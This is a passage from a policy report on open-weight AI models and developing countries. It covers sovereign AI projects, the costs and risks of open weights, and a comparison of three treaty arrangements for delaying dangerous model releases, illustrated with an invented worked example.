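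Developing countries stand to gain from open weights mainly because of cost. The United States and China have 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI* from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* concludes that most developing countries would find it hard to match that investment, but can adapt existing models, especially open ones, for much less. Mozilla found in September that the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price.

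Developers can also teach a downloaded model languages that large companies neglect. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, trained Alibaba's Qwen 3 further to make Sunflower, a model for Uganda's languages. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that Sunbird used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, but they need less computing power to run, fit on a phone and can learn speech as well as text, which helps people who cannot read. Munga thinks African developers pick whichever model suits the job and would switch to American ones if those were competitive.

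Another reason is control of data, since a hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records abroad. Chatham House describes growing concern about the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets the authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored in another country. Its example is Canada, but the law applies equally to data that a Kenyan ministry keeps on an American cloud service. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute publication says that people need to be able to inspect AI used in defence, health care and government. Ukraine chose Gemma as the base for its national language model.

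However, keeping everything at home can make a country more vulnerable to disruption. CNAS (2026) points out that the United Arab Emirates' rules on where data may be stored limited the use of backups in other countries, which left its systems much less resilient in a crisis.

Finally, downloaded weights keep working even if a foreign government later decides to restrict access to the model. Foreign users of a closed model can lose access, as users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did after the American order of June 2026.

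The order caused alarm in India. The Wire cites a report from earlier that month that India had just joined a select group of countries with access to Claude Mythos Preview. The order did not cover that older model, so India may have kept its access, but the episode showed how quickly an American decision could end it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals to create a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and to use open-source and Chinese models. India was backing 12 domestic AI projects, according to Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (2026).

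Some Indian business leaders disagreed. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, who chairs the Tata group's holding company, want India to focus on applications, according to Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models*. Building applications costs less than building a frontier model, but India would still need someone else to supply the model.

Open weights are only a partial protection. Uganda can keep Qwen 3 for ever, but it has no right to the next version.

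### How many government projects use them

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) covers government-backed projects outside the United States and China that invest in a country's own computing, models or data to make it less dependent on foreigners. CNAS calls these projects "sovereign AI". One of the index's compilers analyses the first edition in consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, and CNAS updated the figures in August.

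| | April 2026 edition | August 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| All projects | 139 | 184 |
| Where they are | 56 jurisdictions | 67 countries and the EU |
| Language or other AI models | 50 | about 63 |
| Models with a disclosed base | 23 | 25 |

In the April edition, 40 of the 50 model projects disclosed how they were built. Of these, 17 started from scratch, 19 adapted an open-weight model and four did both. Meta's Llama was the most common base, with 14 uses, followed by France's Mistral with seven, Gemma with six and Qwen with five. Only one project used Qwen before 2025, but one more adopted it each quarter after that.

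These figures mix rich and poor countries. consensusdrift identifies 13 of the adapted models by name or country, and only four are from countries that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income: two from Thailand and one each from Indonesia and Uganda. The 13 are examples rather than a representative sample, but disclosed investment is also concentrated in rich countries. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of it, according to CNAS.

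Poorer countries are catching up with richer ones in starting sovereign AI projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists ten countries that started their first project in early 2026, including Cambodia, Egypt, Ghana, Nepal, Pakistan and Papua New Guinea. It classes all ten as lower- and middle-income, although the World Bank classes one, Uruguay, as high-income. Most new projects build data centres or provide computing, so CNAS's index does not show how many of these governments will adapt open-weight models.

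Two of the adapted models, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Chile's Latam-GPT, are built on Llama. Sahabat-AI serves speakers of Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese. Latam-GPT aims to reflect cultures across Latin America, so it could be useful to Chile's poorer neighbours.

The index leaves out private developers without government backing, so it understates how many people build on open weights. But it is weak evidence about ordinary users, most of whom use closed chatbots. Third World Network cites a RAND analysis of website visits in August 2025, in which American language models received about 93% and Chinese ones about 6%. Those figures are global and exclude models that people run themselves.

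The supply of open weights could shrink even without a treaty. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. It warns that geopolitics and commercial decisions could restrict access further. Meta at first considered its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release, though it later planned to publish version 1.2, and consensusdrift sees signs that Alibaba is also becoming more closed. Some governments are responding by training their own models. About 40% of the model projects in the August edition started from scratch, but roughly two-thirds of these have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

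### How a release rule would affect these projects

Much depends on where the rule draws the line. Sunbird AI built one version of Sunflower on a Qwen 3 model with 14 billion weights, which Alibaba had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight and token:

$$6\times(14\times10^{9})\times(36\times10^{12})\approx3\times10^{24}$$

That is three times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, which would ban training new models of this size. A low compute threshold could therefore prevent another model like Sunflower, even though translating between Ugandan languages does not help anyone hack a power station. If the same threshold only decided which models need testing, the Ugandan developers would have to wait a few weeks or months. A threshold based on capability that covered only the most dangerous models would probably not affect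 them.

Governments in developing countries would also have to follow the rule when they publish model weights. Of the 50 model projects in the April edition, 43 had released their weights or announced that they would. A release agency could exempt small models from its fees and paperwork, since few of these projects are near the frontier.

Even a narrow rule could hurt developing countries in the long run. Developers often use their strongest models to help train smaller ones, so a ban on publishing the strongest models could also slow progress in the smaller ones. Companies might also use the rule as an excuse to stop publishing models that it allows. Developing countries would therefore have reason to ask for a high threshold for what counts as dangerous, and for a promise that developers will keep publishing models below it.

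### Who would suffer most from misuse

Countries with weak cyber and health defences may have the most to lose from dangerous open-weight models. A small ministry or a rural hospital may be no better protected than the undefended network that Kimi K3 broke into in AISI's exercise. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that without investment in safety, accessibility "risks turning into exposure". The paper is about Europe, but its warning applies even more to countries with fewer security staff.

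Cyberattacks can do serious damage without advanced AI, as they did in Costa Rica in 2022. Criminals disabled computer systems across the government, and the president declared a national emergency. A second attack forced the public health service to switch off its digital records.

There is much less evidence about AI. The World Bank cites a Bloomberg report from February 2026 that a hacker used Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data. Claude is a closed model, so the case shows that AI can help attackers in a developing country, but not that open weights increase the harm. No public study appears to compare the harm from open-weight models in rich and poor countries. Poor countries may have fewer digital systems to attack, and criminals after money often prefer richer victims.

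The evidence on biological weapons is also indirect. A new disease would spread across borders, and poor countries would probably wait longest for a vaccine. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with roughly three in four in high-income countries.

As in the worked example, joint withholding helps slow defenders only if they have early access to the withheld model. A treaty that gave defenders in poorer countries no such access could therefore deprive those countries of useful models while offering them little protection.

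### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered benefits to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas.

The treaty sets no amounts or deadlines for sharing nuclear technology, and no supplier has to sell to any particular customer. The IAEA helps members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, but much of the money comes from voluntary contributions, which a country can stop making without breaking the treaty.

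Groups of supplier countries then restricted what members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could buy. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common rules for exports. Many developing countries resented this because governments that already had the technology were deciding, outside the treaty and without consulting them, who else could have it.

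The suppliers had good reason for their restrictions, since the technology that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Iran has long cited Article IV to defend its enrichment programme. But the suppliers weakened their case in 2008, when they exempted India from their main restriction. India had kept its nuclear weapons and stayed outside the treaty, yet it gained much of what members had received for giving up such weapons.

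AI already has the beginnings of supplier clubs. The abandoned American AI Diffusion Rule would have let 18 close partners import advanced chips fairly freely while capping sales to most other countries, including India. The World Bank observes that countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, have strong defence and trade ties with the United States. Developing countries have reason to fear that export rules they had no part in writing would follow a treaty on release.

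### What an AI bargain could offer

Developing countries could ask for four kinds of benefit in exchange for supporting a release rule.

| Benefit | What members would get | Who could take it away | How to make it more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | Use of closed models through a monitored service | The developer or its government | Long contracts, and notice before any suspension |
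| Computing power | Chips, or time in a shared data centre | Chip suppliers and donors | Deliver hardware before the rule takes effect |
| Safe open weights | Regular publication of models below the threshold | Developers, but only for future models | Publish the first models when the treaty starts |
| Help with defence | Early warnings, patches and trained staff | Donors and closed developers | Pay several years' costs in advance |

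Hosted access would give developing countries the strongest models, but it is the least reliable promise, as the June order showed. CNAS advises Washington to make access to American AI more predictable, but a later administration could ignore any assurance that isn't legally binding. A treaty could limit emergency suspensions to named users, or require 90 days' notice before suspending a whole country. Even then, a government that feared an attack might break the treaty and accept the penalty.

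Open weights are the most reliable benefit for developing countries because nobody can take them back, but this also makes them dangerous. A good bargain would give members the weights of safe models. For example, the United States and China could each arrange for the release of a tested model in member countries' languages every six months. If the arrangement collapsed, members would lose future releases but keep the models they had already downloaded.

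A further safeguard could follow the example of the IAEA, which since 2019 has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for eligible members to buy if their normal supply fails. An AI reserve could keep computing power in several countries and run the best open-weight models there, so it would not need to store secret weights that thieves could steal. A member cut off from a closed service could then use models a few months behind. This would help a hospital or tax office, but defenders might still lack the strongest model when they needed it most.

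Computing power is useful only with reliable electricity and people who know how to use it. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says AI could help developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Local data centres still leave countries dependent on foreign suppliers such as Nvidia, which provides the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index.

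Help with defence may be the cheapest offer. If 130 countries each used 1,000 AI runs a year to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and each run cost $85, as a long run with Claude Opus cost AISI, the total would be about $11 million a year. Fixing the weaknesses would cost far more, because governments would need engineers and newer equipment. A fund should pay for those too, because otherwise the weaknesses will be found but not fixed.

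It is less clear why the leading countries would compensate developing countries for accepting restrictions. Many states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty could eventually have built a bomb, so their restraint was valuable, but most developing countries have no frontier model to withhold. They could instead offer to enforce hosting rules, join trade bans against violators and refuse to shelter developers who move abroad to avoid regulation. This gives large markets such as India and Brazil some bargaining power, but very poor countries will have little unless they negotiate as a group.

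The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, may be a better model than Article IV. It gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its main limits, and a later amendment created a fund to help them pay for compliance. A release treaty could include a similar fund and suspend payments to any member that allowed a forbidden release. It could not safely offer extra time, because a dangerous model published in one exempt country would be available everywhere.

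### What developing countries have asked for

The Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, treats AI mainly as a development issue. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered at the UN's Global Dialogue in July, asks for lasting help with skills and institutions, voluntary financing, practical results from the Dialogue, and better coordination within the UN. The statement also supports safe AI and human oversight but does not mention open weights, so neither supporters nor opponents of a release rule can claim the group's backing.

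In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wants governments to promote open-source AI because it allows local applications and avoids dependence on one supplier. It also calls for a Global Fund on AI, compulsory sharing of technology, and a role for developing countries in setting safety standards and tests. Its preference for "interoperability, not uniformity" fits mutual recognition better than a single agency with worldwide rules.

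Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports that the summary stressed the need to help developing countries build and govern AI as well as use it. China supports similar aims. Its ambassador told the meeting to focus on building skills and capacity, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

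India made access a main theme of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that sharing AI and its code would let more people improve it and make it safer. More than 80 countries endorsed the summit's declaration, which referred to a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely. The declaration neither required anyone to publish weights nor set a limit on dangerous releases. According to CNAS, India also used the summit to show two domestic models, Sarvam and Param2.

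Other governments want to avoid committing to one side. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the country would not align itself with Washington or Beijing on AI (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side*). South Africa would probably not join a treaty that only allowed members to use models from one side.

### How much say they would have

The voting rules would decide whether these requests had any effect.

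| Arrangement | Say for developing countries |
|---|---|
| Council of the United States and China, as the MIRI draft has at first | None |
| One vote per UN member, with a two-thirds majority | The G77 could decide alone if all its members agreed |
| Seats by region, as on the OPCW's council | Africa, Asia and Latin America have 26 of 41 seats, two short of two-thirds |
| Some seats for technical leaders, as on the IAEA's board | They can win elected seats, but the leaders always have a place |
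| Consensus among exporters, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement | A veto for the few that belong, and none for the rest |
| Mutual recognition | Little, unless they have a trusted regulator |

Developing countries would have the most power if each country had one vote. The UN has 193 members, so a two-thirds majority is 129 votes, which the G77 countries could reach on their own. But the United States would be unlikely to join an agency on those terms, and without it the agency could not control American releases. The G77 would also be unlikely to vote together on every model, because a country that wants cheap AI and a country recovering from a cyberattack may disagree.

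Under mutual recognition, the developer's home regulator, usually an American or Chinese one, would make most decisions. Choosing a second regulator by lot would help only countries that can test frontier models. Kenya is the only developing country among the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes. A regional institute, shared by several African countries for example, could make more developing countries eligible for selection at a lower cost.

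With red lines, developing countries would have most of their influence during negotiations. Afterwards, the same rule would apply to them as to everyone else, but they might have no vote when an expert committee changed the tests. They should ask for seats on that committee and the right to request a review.

The executive committee of the Montreal Protocol's fund offers a useful compromise. It has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and if they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority of each group. A release agency could use this rule to set its budget, its thresholds and the benefits it promises, so that neither group could change them alone. The rule would work less well for individual releases, because either group could block an urgent refusal. For those, the testers' finding could stand unless a majority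 of each group voted to overturn it.

A vote is of little use to a government that cannot afford to send a delegate. A G77 statement of April 2026 asked for travel support so that developing countries could take part in the Global Dialogue. A release agency would also need to pay for technical advisers, because a delegate who cannot interpret the results of a hacking test has to rely on the countries whose models are under review to explain them.

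## One release followed through the three arrangements

The following case is invented, including its dates and numbers. A company in state A finishes a model on day 0 and plans to publish the weights on day 30. In the company's own tests, the model builds working attacks on three of ten listed programs, just enough to cross a capability threshold that all the states have accepted. A rival in state B will finish an equally capable model on day 120. State C has no frontier developer, but its tax office and hospitals plan to build on the company's model. C is also slow to install security fixes on its public networks.

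With no rules, attackers and defenders would both get the model on day 30. Most countries would then need 90 days to fix the flaws it can exploit, and C would need 180. Attackers could use the model against each country during that time.

At first, A, B and C are all members. In all three arrangements, official testing runs from day 10 to day 55, and defenders in member states get monitored access from day 10, because withholding the weights would protect few people without it. Most countries then finish their fixes on day 100, and C finishes on day 190.

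### Under an international agency

The company notifies the agency through A's government on day 0. The agency draws two foreign institutes by lot to work with A's own. The team tests the model on the company's machines and records the hash of the weights, so that the company cannot publish a different file later. Developers often change a model after outside evaluators have seen it, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

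On day 55 the team confirms the three attacks and recommends a delay. The agency's board has 15 members, including C, and A fails to get the ten votes it needs to overturn the recommendation. On day 70 the board decides that C's government may run a copy on its own guarded machines from day 90, after the appeal period ends. Everyone else gets the weights on day 190, when C's networks are ready. Commey suggests a similar arrangement for emergency responders, who could keep an approved model on their own systems without anyone publishing it.

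A board more eager to please A might have chosen day 100, which would have exposed C's networks for 90 days.

In the meantime the company can sell monitored access online, but it must store the weights securely and log which employees use them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes similar rules in the American voluntary review, which limits employees' access for up to 30 days. The company at least knows the agency's deadlines in advance. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the order behind the American review sets no deadline for the government's response and gives developers little chance to challenge a decision that the review covers their model.

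By waiting until day 190, the company loses a 90-day lead, because its rival in B finishes on day 120, passes the same tests by day 175 and also publishes on day 190. Developers have voluntarily accepted long delays before. OpenAI published the largest version of its GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed a closed model by six weeks to improve its safeguards and limited its employees' use of the model, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

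### Under treaty red lines

The company notifies only A's designated institute, which does the testing alone. On day 55 the institute finds the three attacks, and publishing the weights becomes illegal under A's law. There is no vote, and nobody considers how far defenders have got or what C needs.

The company has two ways to publish before the treaty's numbers come up for renewal. One is to go back to a copy saved before the last stage of training and repeat that stage without the material on cyberattacks. If this takes 20 days and a new test takes 45, the company can publish the safer version on day 120. C's tax office would probably not notice any difference between this version and the original.

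The company can also wait for defenders to fix the flaws. The sample clause counts only attacks on fully updated programs, so the original model may then fall below the threshold. A retest that starts on day 100 would finish on day 145. The ban continues if the model finds new flaws in the updated programs. Otherwise the company can publish, although C's networks will stay exposed until they are fully updated on day 190.

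The treaty does not regulate online access, so A's government can decide which foreigners get it. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the American government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to offer GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners, with officials approving each customer's access. C's hospitals might have to wait for similar permission from A and could lose access later, so the safer version suits them better because they can keep it.

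B's developer faces the same ban and can prepare a safer version of its own. It may not know how A's model did, since A's institute does not have to publish the result.

### Under mutual recognition

The company notifies A's regulator, which informs the other members. By day 10 the members have drawn a second regulator by lot, and the two regulators test the model separately. Members need some assurance that both regulators' laboratories are competent. International accreditation networks already support mutual recognition in other fields, but *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points out that governments and industry would have to extend them to AI.

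On day 55 both regulators find three attacks. They can still approve the release if they give reasons. A's regulator wants to approve it immediately, which would let the company publish on day 69, after other members have had 14 days to object. The second regulator refuses to allow it before day 100, when its own country will have finished its fixes. Both have to agree, so the company publishes on day 100. With a more lenient second regulator, the company could have published on day 69 and left most countries exposed for 31 days.

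C can object during the 14 days, but an objection only leads to a repeat of disputed tests, and nobody disputes these. C's networks are therefore exposed for 90 days. C also gains, because its tax office can start work on day 100 without paying for its own tests.

Before then, the company can sell online access in any member country that accepts A's approval of the service. The rival in B finishes on day 120, when an equally capable model is already public, so the regulators have little reason to hold back the rival's model.

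### If state B stays outside

Now B's developer publishes on day 120 without asking anyone. Most countries have finished their fixes by then, but C has not, so it is exposed for at least 70 days under every arrangement. If the rival had been ready on day 60, most countries would also have been exposed, for 40 days.

The agency copes best because it can approve A's release for day 190 or for the day an equally capable model becomes public, whichever comes first. A then publishes soon after B, and C, which has had its own copy since day 90, has no need to switch to B's model.

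Under red lines, the sample clause lifts the ban once a downloadable model meets the trigger, but A's institute would need until about day 165 to test B's model. The retest of A's original model finishes on day 145. By either date, users have had B's model for weeks. The company's best chance of keeping C as a customer is to have the safer version ready on day 120.

Under mutual recognition, members can keep B's model off their hosting sites and out of public purchasing. But A's regulator will press harder for publication on day 69, which would give its own company a 51-day lead.

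A might consider leaving the arrangement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a treaty that limits training. The period is four months because an outside state might build a large data centre in about that time, and members need time to stay ahead. If A gave notice on day 0, it would be free on about day 120, too late to publish before B. Finke also thinks members might be able to leave under general treaty law if an outsider unexpectedly caught up. A would have trouble using that argument, because the law concerns changes the parties did not foresee, and everyone knew B had stayed outside.

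### If two testing bodies disagree

Suppose one institute finds three working attacks and another finds two. Real tests can differ this much depending on what the testers count. In July 2026 CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, although the model never ran code of its choice on the target. A red line at 30% would have blocked its release, while a rule that counted only that most serious outcome would have allowed it. The way the model was hosted meant CAISI could run only some of its tests, so its overall estimate was less certain, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

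Luck can also produce a disagreement. If the third attack works in one attempt out of ten and each institute makes five attempts, each has a 41% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). Two equally careful institutes would disagree about whether it works 48% of the time.

Red lines work worst here, because only the findings of A's institute count. The institute has a 59% chance of missing the third attack, and if it does, the company can publish the weights on day 55. Even if another country's institute finds the attack the next week, A will not have broken the treaty.

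Mutual recognition works best here. The highest valid result counts, and a joint team repeats the disputed attack during the 14-day wait. With 30 attempts, the team has a 96% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. The release date stays at day 100.

The agency does nearly as well. Its three institutes pool their attempts, so they are less likely to miss the attack through bad luck. But they share one test environment, and a fault in it could mislead all three. Two separate laboratories would be more likely to notice such a fault.

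### If the weights leak on day 20

A thief posts the weights online on day 20, when testing has barely started. Most countries need another 80 days to finish their fixes, and country C needs another 170. The outcome is almost as bad as having no rules, and no arrangement can do much about it.

The agency handles the theft slightly better than the other two arrangements because it can warn all its members at once. After the company reports the theft, the agency can ask hosting sites to remove copies, and it can tell defenders what the testers have found so far.

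It can also reconsider the release. Commey examines a case in which a hostile state already has an equally capable model. Publishing with default safeguards is then better than withholding if

$$\Delta b+\Delta h_D-\Delta m>\rho\,\Delta I$$

Here Δb is the yearly gain for ordinary users, Δh_D is the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, and Δm is the extra misuse by opportunistic attackers. ΔI is the one-time loss from making the weights impossible to recall, and the discount rate ρ converts it to a yearly amount. After a leak, most of that loss has already happened, which strengthens the case for publishing. But some unskilled attackers may not find a copy once the main sites have removed it. The board could therefore give C and other vetted users the weights immediately and make everyone else wait until at least day 100.

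Under red lines, a leak could help the company, because the exception for models that are already public would lift the ban on releasing its model. A company that wanted to publish would therefore have a reason to guard its weights badly. The exception should exclude stolen models, at least for the company that lost them.

Other members might still suspect that the company staged the theft. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would require a state to open a suspicious site within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. But the council would first have to agree unanimously to the inspection, and the best evidence may be a computer log that someone can delete in seconds.

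Under mutual recognition, each member deals with its own hosting sites and defenders. Countries with good regulators can act quickly, but C may be late to hear of a theft. A's regulator might also play down the theft for fear of losing the other members' trust.

The table shows how many days attackers have a model of this ability before defenders finish their fixes. Each entry gives the figure for most countries first, then the figure for C. The row on disagreement assumes that A's institute is the one that misses the third attack.

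| Case | Agency | Red lines | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three states are members | 0 / 0 | 0 / 45 | 0 / 90 |
| B stays outside | 0 / 70 | 0 / 70 | 0 / 90 |
| Testing bodies disagree | 0 / 0 | 45 / 135 | 0 / 90 |
| Weights leak on day 20 | 80 / 170 | 80 / 170 | 80 / 170 |

### The three arrangements compared

If the company publishes on day 30 without permission, the missing approval proves the breach at once under the agency and mutual recognition. Under red lines, A can claim until tests finish on day 55 that the model is harmless. This delay matters because a government's reputation suffers less if it can spend weeks disputing the facts, and Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, at least while no member can shut down another's AI hardware.

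In the comparison below, delay is the time from day 30, when the company planned to publish, to the actual release. The delays assume that A, B and C are all members. The row on membership applies the case to the United States and China.

| | Agency | Red lines | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay achieved | 160 days for the public, 60 for C's government | 90 days for the safer version, 115 for the original if it passes a retest | 70 days, or 39 with a lenient second regulator |
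| Information demanded | Most: two foreign institutes work with the model, and the board sees their findings | Least: only A's institute needs access | A second regulator needs full access, and other members see the results |
| Dependence on US and Chinese membership | High: the agency cannot delay releases by a country outside it | High: a strong release by either country from outside lifts the ban for members | Lower for sharing tests and closing markets, but equally high for preventing releases |
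| Effect on state C | Has a vote, gets an early copy and has time to finish its fixes | Gets a safer version it can keep, but has no say over the original | Saves the cost of testing, but has little say and is exposed for 90 days |
| Behaviour after a breach | Quick finding, after which members can impose penalties, but a powerful state may stop cooperating | Slower finding, because members first have to show that the model meets the trigger | Members stop accepting A's approvals and close their markets, which is hard to do to a large state |
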